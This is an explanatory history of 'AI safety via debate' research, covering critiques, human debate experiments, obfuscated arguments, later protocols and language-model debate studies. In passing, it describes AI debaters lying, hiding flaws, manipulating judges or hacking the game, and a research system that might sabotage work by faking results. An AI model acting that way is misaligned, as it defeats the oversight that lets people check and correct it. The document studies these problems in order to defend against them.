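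The critics on the forum mostly liked the paper but criticised its details. Gworley (2018), in *Thoughts on AI Safety via Debate*, objected that a debater cannot change its answer. If hearing about Bali makes Alice realise that Hawaii would be better than both Bali and her own answer, she loses by admitting it, and the user never gets the better answer. The paper argues that only the end of training matters, because an Alice who has lost that debate should learn to open with Hawaii next time. This works for familiar kinds of question, but a debater might also discover something during a debate that earlier practice had not taught it. Gworley also saw no compelling reason to believe that a judge could reliably punish lies.

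Dai's objections were more technical. One was that short debates favour answers with short justifications. If the task is to write software, a debater may be able to show in a sentence that its program is faster, but not that its design is sound, so debaters would come to write fast programs with poor designs. Irving accepted that the bias exists and suggested it could also be called a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought it was still unclear which description was better.

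Another objection concerned conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could only attack claims that were too confident. Dai noted that even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some pieces, so the opponent can put all its effort into finding the worst one and defeat the honest side. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but did not have one ready.

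Another participant pointed out that a debater can create private information by running a long calculation before the debate. An opponent that hasn't run the same calculation can't show that the reported result is false. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power. Later experiments with people ran into a related problem, the obfuscated argument.

The thread also shows that the authors did not fully agree. The paper considers the danger that a very capable system might manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. It proposes keeping statements short, so that an attempt would take several turns and the opponent could expose it. Dai asked how anyone could know that the opponent would notice in time. Christiano answered that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack" and called the paper's wording a compromise that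 was not far from his own view. He thought short statements would help but would not solve the problem.

Irving and colleagues revised the paper on 22 October 2018, apparently changing little. The six-pixel results match those in OpenAI's May announcement. The passages on manipulation and weak evidence that Dai quoted are unchanged, and the sections are in the order in which Gworley discussed them. The reference to *Supervising strong learners* must be new, because that paper only came out in October.

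"AI safety via debate" describes results that would count against its proposal. If the judge's opinion still swings with every new statement at the end of a debate, the method is not working. If whoever speaks first nearly always wins, the game is flawed. If a liar regularly beats an honest player in front of human judges, the central claim is false for that kind of question. However, Irving and colleagues admitted that while they could tell if debaters pleaded ignorance too often to be useful, they might not be able to tell if debaters should have pleaded ignorance and did not.

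### What debate leaves to other methods

In their conclusion, Irving and colleagues name three safety problems that debate does not address: adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), distributional shift, and safe exploration, the last two of which are also listed in *Concrete Problems*. They expected that any complete solution would need other algorithms alongside debate or something like it, and called for research on how the pieces interact.

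Safe exploration is relevant to debate itself. The theoretical argument is about where training ends up, and the paper notes that training "could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned". A half-trained debater could stumble on a way to manipulate the judge, or to break into the program that runs the game, and use it long before reaching the equilibrium at which honesty is best.

OpenAI described debate in its announcement as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, but did not claim that it would guarantee the trained system pursued those goals robustly. This fits how the team later divided its work between Reflection and Robustness. At least on paper, the theoretical proposal depended on progress in the kind of research under way in the team's empirical strand.

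In his interview, Irving described two approaches to safety. One is to solve a specific problem, such as how to stop an agent from taking actions it can't undo, and work out later how the solution fits into the whole. The other is to propose an algorithm that has some chance of solving the entire problem, find out where it falls short, and add what is missing. He preferred the second approach and saw debate as potentially the "top level frame", though he added that this would not make it the most important part. Interpretability was one of the additions he had in mind, because a debater that could inspect its opponent's internal workings could expose a malicious motive as well as a false statement.

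He also considered one problem with debate unresolved. If the model that predicts human verdicts has to be as capable as a person before the debaters can learn from it, somebody must first align that model, and debate cannot help with that. He hoped that checking whether one statement follows from another would be much easier than producing a long argument.

Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) set out in detail what a safety case would need besides debate. The sketch is about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The case for trusting the system rests on four claims: that it has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest while in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.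 Irving and colleagues started from only the second claim. The first depends on guarantees about how thoroughly training explores, the third on continuing to train the system while people use it, and the fourth on what the company lets the system do.

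## The call for social scientists

Debate can only work if human judges usually side with the honest debater, but the judge in the experiment with handwritten digits was a neural network. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should test the human part of debate straight away, in experiments without machine learning. The paper was published in February 2019 in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. It reports two informal trials, but its main purpose was to recruit people who knew how to run such experiments properly.

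### Learning values from unreliable answers

The argument starts from the team's usual method, in which an AI system learns from people's answers to questions about what they want. Written rules would not be enough. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell gave the example of the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Knocking a person over while shaking hands breaks the rule, but pushing the same person out of the path of a car does not. People see the difference at once, while a programmer would have to define harm and need for every situation.

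If people answered every question about their values reliably, the only uncertainty left would be about the machine learning. Irving and Askell gave four reasons why they don't:

- Quick, intuitive judgments are biased, for instance in favour of one's own group.
- Some questions require knowledge the person lacks. To decide whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, one has to know both medicine and law.
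- Some questions take more thinking than anyone can do, such as designing the best transit system for a city.
- The right answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Asking previous players how much one *should* give back may reveal the local norm, but asking how much most people do give back may not.

The wording of a question can change what a model learns from the answers. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, mentions a finding that people may judge an action more or less harshly depending on whether the question contains the word "morally".

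Irving and Askell thought a right answer still exists in these cases. One could define alignment by the answer a person would give if somebody pointed out their biases and gave them all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell called this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers normally use for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments until the two agree. Christiano's HCH was an earlier attempt to define what a person would conclude with unlimited help.

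They were cautious about the idea. Real moral judgment is messy, and there may be no perfectly rational person underneath the errors for the procedure to uncover. They also expected people to go on disagreeing at reflective equilibrium. An AI system would count as aligned if it recognised what it did not know and chose actions that were acceptable however the disagreement turned out. If it could not find such an action, it could usually do nothing and let people deliberate further, though not in an emergency such as a car's brakes failing. Waiting is less safe if other developers don't wait, which is why Christiano insisted that aligned systems be competitive.

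### A threshold for judges

Debate could make people's answers better or worse. If a judge has a prejudice but is willing to drop it when challenged, an honest debater can win by pointing it out. But if she likes to hear it confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and training will teach them to do that.

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate amplifies judges' strengths if their ability is above a certain level and their weaknesses otherwise. In her talk, Askell had called this level the "positive amplification threshold" and described the required quality as a mixture of rationality and goodness.

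Voting has a threshold of this kind, described by Condorcet's jury theorem. Irving and Askell mentioned the theorem when they asked whether teams judge better than individuals. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 11 judges is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the figures fall to 25% and 2%. The threshold is 50%, and below it, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. In a debate, the amplification comes from the debaters' skill, because better debaters more reliably find the arguments that move the judge, good or bad.

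Unlike the jury theorem, the conjecture about debate has no proof. Irving and his earlier co-authors had derived a similar threshold from the PSPACE argument, in which the judge never makes a mistake. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the threshold model as "only intuition" and gives two ways it could fail. There could be a wide middle range of ability in which debate neither clearly helps nor harms, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Even if there was a threshold, nobody knew whether people were above or below it.

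Irving and Askell took some hope from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results for a year or two afterwards. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether researchers could find or train "superjudges", and whether people who judge debates well on one subject also judge them well on others.

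### People in place of machines

The language models of early 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead, with two as debaters and a third as judge. Researchers who study how people use computers had long tested unfinished systems in a similar way, by having a hidden person play the part of the machine, but in these debates no one would need to be hidden.

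The experiments were meant to find out whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the debaters are random volunteers, honesty may win only because most people are bad at lying. So the experimenters have to let the debaters practise and keep those who win often. Even then, there may be a better lie that nobody has found.

Irving and Askell listed nine conditions for a good task, the last two of them optional:

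- The experimenters know the right answer. Debate is meant for questions where nobody does, but an experiment without a known answer has no way to measure success.
- There is a plausible false answer. If the question is whether it is raining and the judge can look outside, an honest win means nothing.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise one could simply ask the judge.
- The full argument is too long for the debate. If one side can write out a complete proof, its opponent makes no difference.
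- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
- The debaters have no tells, such as a change of voice or a pause to invent a lie, which an AI system would not have.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically meaningful result.
- The task involves a known bias, so that the experiment can show whether debate reduces or amplifies it.
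- The task is realistic and resembles the scientific or ethical questions that people may one day put to AI systems.

Some of these conditions conflict. Few people know a subject well enough to debate it, and those who do may be poor liars. Questions that involve prejudice often have no agreed answer.

### A puppy behind a rectangle

Irving and Askell described two kinds of trial. One was the cat-or-dog game on the team's website. Two debaters see a photograph, and one has to lie about which animal it shows. The judge sees a blank screen on which the debaters can draw rectangles and claim anything about what is inside them. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence that has to be true.

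In their example, the photograph shows a puppy. Red, who is honest, marks a long floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. Red answers that part of the head would then be next to it, and marks a patch of brick there. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the ear, and marks a rectangle of a single colour. Blue resigns. A pixel is little help in judging whether something is an ear, but it can disprove a claim about a small patch of a single colour, so the honest player tries to narrow the dispute until checking a pixel can settle it.

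The task meets most of the conditions, because the debaters know the answer, the judge knows almost nothing, and photographs are easy to find. The honest player won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result. A judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, and the liar would probably stumble. The judge would then be right because people find it hard to lie quickly, but a trained model might not have that difficulty.

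### The layperson who chose the liar

For a more realistic test, people at OpenAI held a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. Christiano took part. One debate was about whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. P consists of the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. For BPP, the computer can also make random choices, as long as it is right at least two-thirds of the time.

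To limit cues that might reveal who was lying, the debaters wrote a transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, not because of any sophisticated deception. The mistake would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater never found out about it.

In the next debate, the judge could interrupt. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has any input that makes it output "true". Red, the liar, claimed that Shor's quantum algorithm does it in about $N^2$ steps for $N$ inputs. Blue said the time almost certainly grows exponentially. The best general quantum method takes about $2^{N/2}$ steps, so for 100 inputs the two answers are 10,000 steps and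 about $10^{15}$. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia truthfully and lie about everything else.

They eventually narrowed the dispute to a single step of Red's supposed algorithm. A quantum state gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes are the probabilities, so the squares must add up to 1. Red's step took a small amount from one amplitude and added it to another. In an invented example, the squares of the amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Moving 0.06 from the larger to the smaller gives 0.74 and 0.66, whose squares add up to about 0.98. Blue quoted the rule from Wikipedia and pointed out the contradiction.

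All the judges, including those who only read the transcript, correctly identified the liar. Irving and Askell published the debate as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as data. One weakness is that the later judges could read the first judge's comments, some of which openly doubted Red. Nobody checked the argument closely, either. Blue's final formula adds an amount that Red's definition subtracts. The contradiction holds either way, but Red didn't object, and the judge had already admitted that much of the discussion was "over my head". The judges may have relied partly on Red's evasiveness, which a better liar would have avoided.

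The change to the rules lasted. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the original game, in which the judge stays silent until the end, was "just not the right thing to do, obviously". He expected debaters to ask for the judge's opinion on their own, because an honest debater can correct a misunderstanding if it learns of it in time. Filan objected that this would also help a debater who wanted to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe if a malicious debater's only limitation was that it did not know the judge well.

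### What a result would be worth

Most social scientists want findings that hold in everyday life, so an artificial laboratory setting counts against an experiment. Irving and Askell had more freedom because they wanted to build something. If untrained judges do badly, researchers can train them or choose others. If people are very bad at a certain kind of question, researchers can try to stop AI systems from answering it.

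Irving and Askell hoped experiments would show, for example, that one set of debate rules reliably works better than another. They thought such comparisons were more likely to hold for future systems, and didn't expect an experiment to prove that a form of debate was safe. But an AI debater will have different strengths from a person, so a rule that restrains human liars, such as the 15-second quiz in the cat-or-dog game, may not be the best one for machines.

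A clear failure would be easier to interpret. Irving and Askell expected alignment to become harder as systems grew more capable, so if honest people lost debates to liars, there would be little reason to expect honest superhuman systems to win. For this reason, they thought a negative result might be more valuable than a positive one, and that it would leave time to try other methods or to slow dangerous development through policy. Experiments with people also meant that the theoretical work could be tested, and could fail, before the machines it was designed for existed.

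### Video games, robotics and gridworlds

Irving and Askell wrote that AI safety research was often "limited to simple tasks in video games, robotics, or gridworlds" (small artificial worlds made of squares). They thought problems on the human side might only appear when people discuss questions of value in ordinary language, and they did not want to wait until machine learning could handle such discussions.

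The description fits much of their own team's work. The human-preferences paper used Atari games and simulated robots, and Irving and Amodei also co-wrote the 2018 follow-up, which added human demonstrations and again used Atari. Gridworlds were more of a DeepMind speciality. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites experiments in all three settings as evidence that learning from human answers works "at least in simple cases". It is no less critical of the theoretical strand, noting that earlier tests of debate and similar methods had used only synthetic or toy tasks.

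This is only a limited criticism of the empirical work. An experiment can test whether a reward model learns from a few hundred comparisons without asking people moral questions. The simple tasks had also revealed some human weaknesses, such as evaluators approving of a robot hand that wasn't holding anything, but these were errors of perception. The experiments couldn't show whether judges would display racial bias or fall for a bad argument, because watching two-second clips of Pong gave them no opportunity to do either.

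The team's next experiments with human feedback, later in 2019, used language models, while Safety Gym went back to simulated robots. Irving told Filan that they moved to language because their safety algorithms involved people and machines talking problems through. He, Christiano and Amodei had been working out these algorithms through thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and they needed real language to find out how the algorithms behaved.

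### Who OpenAI hired

OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was hiring social scientists to work full-time on these experiments. Several of its researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led the workshop, and the group continued to meet regularly.

Askell had begun recruiting in her 2018 talk, where she asked experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists to email her. Askell, whose own field was formal ethics, told the audience that philosophy was less useful for running social science experiments than they might think, and that the team needed people who could run them and analyse the data.

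It isn't clear how many social scientists OpenAI hired. Irving hired Barnes to run the human debates, as he told Filan and, in 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Her previous job was as research assistant to Shane Legg, chief scientist at the AI company DeepMind, according to Filan. A later notice from OpenAI, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, advertised for machine learning engineers and researchers. According to the notice, conceptual research and experiments on debates between people together made up 20% of the team's work.

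This is far from the scale that Irving and Askell had imagined. They could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take tens of millions of short interactions with tens of thousands of people, and many social scientists to get good information from them. Askell based her estimate on the amount of data that existing systems had needed, such as a Go program that had played nearly five million games against itself.

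### Was the title too broad?

A few years later, a computational cognitive scientist who had long looked for a way to contribute to AI safety complained on a discussion forum that people were reading too much into the title. The critic thought Irving and Askell had wanted a handful of researchers who had doctorates, had experience with large experiments on people, and could program. The critic estimated that all organisations together had at most two such openings a year, and said that an economist or anthropologist who took the title at face value would find almost no jobs.

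The critic was right about the jobs, but readers had some reason to interpret the call more broadly. Irving and Askell listed economics, political science, neuroscience and law among the relevant fields, and wrote about a large interdisciplinary project. They combined a forecast of what alignment might eventually require and an advertisement for a few positions under one title.

Some who replied to the critic said that vacancies are a poor measure of need. One thought the field could use 5,000 or more social scientists over the next thirty years, and another had found sociologists extremely useful on AI safety projects for the British government. These replies make a good case for social science in AI policy, but they are much less relevant to whether anyone needs more of the experiments on debate judges that Irving and Askell had asked for.

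Another social scientist objected on a different forum that the proposal was really cognitive science. Anthropologists and sociologists study how values arise among people in a particular place and time, whereas the proposed experiments put individual judges in a laboratory. Averaging their answers across cultures could produce a set of values that nobody holds. Irving and Askell had acknowledged that values differ between cultures but wrote mostly about aligning a system with one person, because they thought even that was hard.

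### The call in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent response comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body where Irving was chief scientist until 2026. On 1 August 2025, Irving posted a list of research problems in cognitive science for the Alignment Project, UK AISI's funding programme. UK AISI says the 2019 paper inspired the problems on scalable oversight. One is whether giving more weight to the answers of more confident judges improves training. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million, for researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. The programme gets around the shortage of jobs by paying academics to do the research where they already work. It also uses the name "cognitive science", which is narrower and which the critics had thought more accurate.

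Irving co-founded his next organisation, Resolution, to work on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that it is starting with learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, AI personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Social science isn't on the list, although scalable oversight could include it. He also plans to rely heavily on automated research.

The original reason for using human debaters was that machines could not yet argue. Irving said in the same interview that models still lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. If he is right, long debates between people can still reveal problems that current models are too weak to show.

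## Testing debate with people and models

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI ran the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had called for, with people as both debaters and judges. The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares their problem to hiring a physicist. Paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. The researchers wanted rules under which a layperson would get honest answers, because similar rules might work for training a machine that is better at physics than any person.

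### Physics puzzles for lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader is asked whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and becomes that same weight of water when it melts. One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose.

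In the original, more conventional plan, debaters would write statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would judge the transcripts. The researchers would compare the results with how often judges were right before reading anything and how often they were right after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The second comparison is close to the one missing from the experiment with handwritten digits.

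They never completed this comparison. The workers rushed, so the researchers switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Barnes and colleagues then set a simpler target: judges should be right more than 90% of the time, and everyone involved should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. This was also much quicker to check than a statistical difference from a baseline.

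The researchers reported no win rates, so readers learn which tricks defeated the honest side but not how often. This is still useful for finding holes in the rules, since one dependable trick shows that a set of rules fails. But it is weak evidence that any change to the rules helped, and for that we mostly have to take the researchers' word.

### How the liars won, and what changed

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent asked what uneven density meant and added a question of their own. In theory, an honest debater should be able to steer the debate towards the flaw in the other side's case, but the honest debaters often couldn't.

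The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater supported their position with two to four claims, 250 characters in total, and then objected to the other's claims. The next round was about a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

The narrower debates revealed a problem with ambiguity. One dishonest argument said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" can mean two things:

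- If it means the water displaced by the ice alone, it does increase, but the water need not spill over.
- If it means the water displaced by the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.

The dishonest debater could defend whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that supported it. Honest debaters could not reliably explain this tactic in the space they had.

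The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from when the opponent made a claim, before the opponent knew which part would be challenged. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater knows which part to challenge, and if it doesn't, they can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues also proved that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

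Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described further changes. One dealt with overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rule scored debaters by the logarithm of that probability. The dishonest debater now gains about 0.02 when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of

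$$0.02 \times 5.3 - 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.09$$

per claim, so honesty pays.

They also began to screen judges, because workers from another online service had been inattentive or had reasoned poorly. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who were careful but still needed the debate.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

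None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. To illustrate the problem with a small number, suppose neither debater knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Both have run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors, but Alice claims that it is prime anyway.

1. Alice says that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and neither does any number from 46 to 89. Together these statements would prove her claim, because a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, here just under 90.
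2. Bob knows that at least one statement is false, but not which. He guesses and challenges the one about 2 to 45.
3. Alice splits that range in two, and Bob has to guess again.
4. After six or seven rounds they are down to a single number, say 17. The judge divides 8,051 by 17, finds a remainder and rules for Alice.

Bob wins only if his guesses lead him to 83, which has roughly a 1 in 88 chance of happening. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, he knew which of Alice's numbers was wrong.

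A judge could try all 88 divisions here, but Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. If Bob could reliably tell which half to challenge, he could factor it. Bob does have a good argument, a proof that his test is reliable. But Alice can make the same complaint about it, that there must be a mistake somewhere and she can't tell where. Any step the judge checks will be correct in Bob's proof and almost certainly correct in Alice's.

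Barnes and Christiano did not think factoring would be a real problem for debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that Alice's kind of argument is much less trustworthy. They were more worried about ordinary arguments. Barnes had already come across one while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly certain this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

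To build such an argument, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both of those statements in the same way. In a version that Barnes and Christiano worked out in formal logic, every level doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

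As far as they could tell, this could be done for every physics question they had studied. A reader asked in the comments whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, and the answer was "Not systematically". So the claim that the flaws are hard to find is based mainly on the experience of a small group.

Judges who refused to trust long arguments would also have distrusted honest ones, because those were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of its structure filled in. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

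### Best play and affordable play

The PSPACE theorem guarantees that a false claim has a winning reply, but assumes that the honest debater will find that reply. In an obfuscated argument, the winning reply exists but takes too much computation to find. Bob can know that Alice is wrong, argue as well as anyone with his resources could, and still lose. If that happens often, self-play will reward Alice for learning to hide her mistakes, even though the theorem holds for perfect players.

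Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, one can trust debate only for problems in the complexity class MA, which have proofs of polynomial length that a judge can check quickly with the help of random choices. But if a proof is short enough to write down, a model trained to imitate a human checker can read all of it, so there's no need for a complicated debate. Debate was originally attractive because debaters could establish the truth of an argument far too long for anyone to write out.

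Iterated amplification has the same weakness. It can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and people can't always distinguish such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

Experts also know many things they can't prove to a layperson in reasonable time. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is going wrong without having an argument against it. Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably be better than more human debates for learning when to trust this kind of knowledge.

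Barnes and colleagues had said in advance that if debate failed, the ideal result would be a crisp problem showing why it is impossible for at least some kinds of question. The obfuscated argument, which came to light when people debated a question about icebergs, comes close. It changed the minds of debate's inventors about how much the method could do, though it did not prove that debate fails.

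### Two replies from theory

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits debate to arguments that the honest debater can check in full. In its simplest form, Alice writes out a whole calculation, Bob repeats it and points out a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The method assumes that the answer follows from a procedure of polynomial length whose individual steps a person could judge. Under that assumption, the theorem guarantees that the honest side needs only polynomial work, so Bob can check every step and Alice can't hide a flaw.

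The protocol therefore stays within roughly the limit Barnes and Christiano found. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this limit matters in practice because an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person can judge is too long for the AI to produce. If the length of the human version grows as the square of the AI's, a million steps of AI reasoning become a trillion steps in the human version.

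In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which directly addresses obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the game about 8,051, Bob no longer has to say which half of the range contains a factor. He can give each half a 50% chance, and Alice can beat that estimate only if she knows more about where the factor is, so hiding it no longer helps her if she can't find it either.

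By their theorem, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent, provided that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps that all have to hold is unstable. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%, the estimated chance that the whole chain holds falls to about 37%. Alice may be unable to show that any one estimate is wrong, so a true answer may fail to win. The long honest arguments about physics may well have been unstable in this way, so debate's usefulness depends heavily on how many true and important conclusions have stable arguments.

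In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Debates between language models

From 2022 to 2024, most experiments used reading comprehension, with debaters who could see a long text and a judge who couldn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges. In 2023, debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, one group found that debates between language models helped judges who could not see the text, while another had mixed results when judges could see everything the debaters saw. A judge who can't see a text benefits from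 any relevant quotation, so some of the successes may have come from debaters finding evidence rather than exposing lies.

Most of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. OpenAI had planned to use this baseline but dropped it.

Few of these studies trained the debaters, although the 2018 proposal is a training method. Anthropic did train them, but *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reported no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success, again on reading comprehension, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

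### Can people change their minds?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger tests of debate with human judges, with 507 taking part. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

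Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The researchers treat this as support for debate with human judges, and it is some of the best evidence available. But the debate group began below 50%, so if everyone in it had forgotten their first answers and guessed, accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points. The percentages also fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be chance.

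Combining judges in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting them discuss the debate with one another didn't help. This was still well below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted, though their judges could spend longer and sometimes ask questions.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. These are the results for models that had not been told to hold a particular belief:

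| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could not improve their accuracy much. The result for Gemma, a small open model, is more worrying. It did much better before it was given the arguments, even though one debater always defended the truth.

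### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. A strong model solves a problem and defends its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the answer is right. The baseline is a fairer form of consultancy, in which the strong model defends the answer it actually gave and there is no critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

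They used five pairs of models and a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two (+1.4 and −0.2). Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. A later version with added mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That resembles the threshold Irving and Askell had conjectured, although the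 weaker judges here gained nothing from debate rather than being misled by it. Five pairs of models are too few to locate a threshold.

Almost all the benefit on these problems came from a single critique, and later turns made no measurable difference. This is less encouraging for the 2018 proposal, whose PSPACE result relies on many turns. Elasky and colleagues measured only how well judges scored existing answers, so rebuttals might still matter during training.

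### Training against an opponent

The experiment closest to the original proposal comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to debate competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The trained model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is the remaining share.

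They compared this with two other training methods. In one, the judge rewarded Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the correct final answer, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

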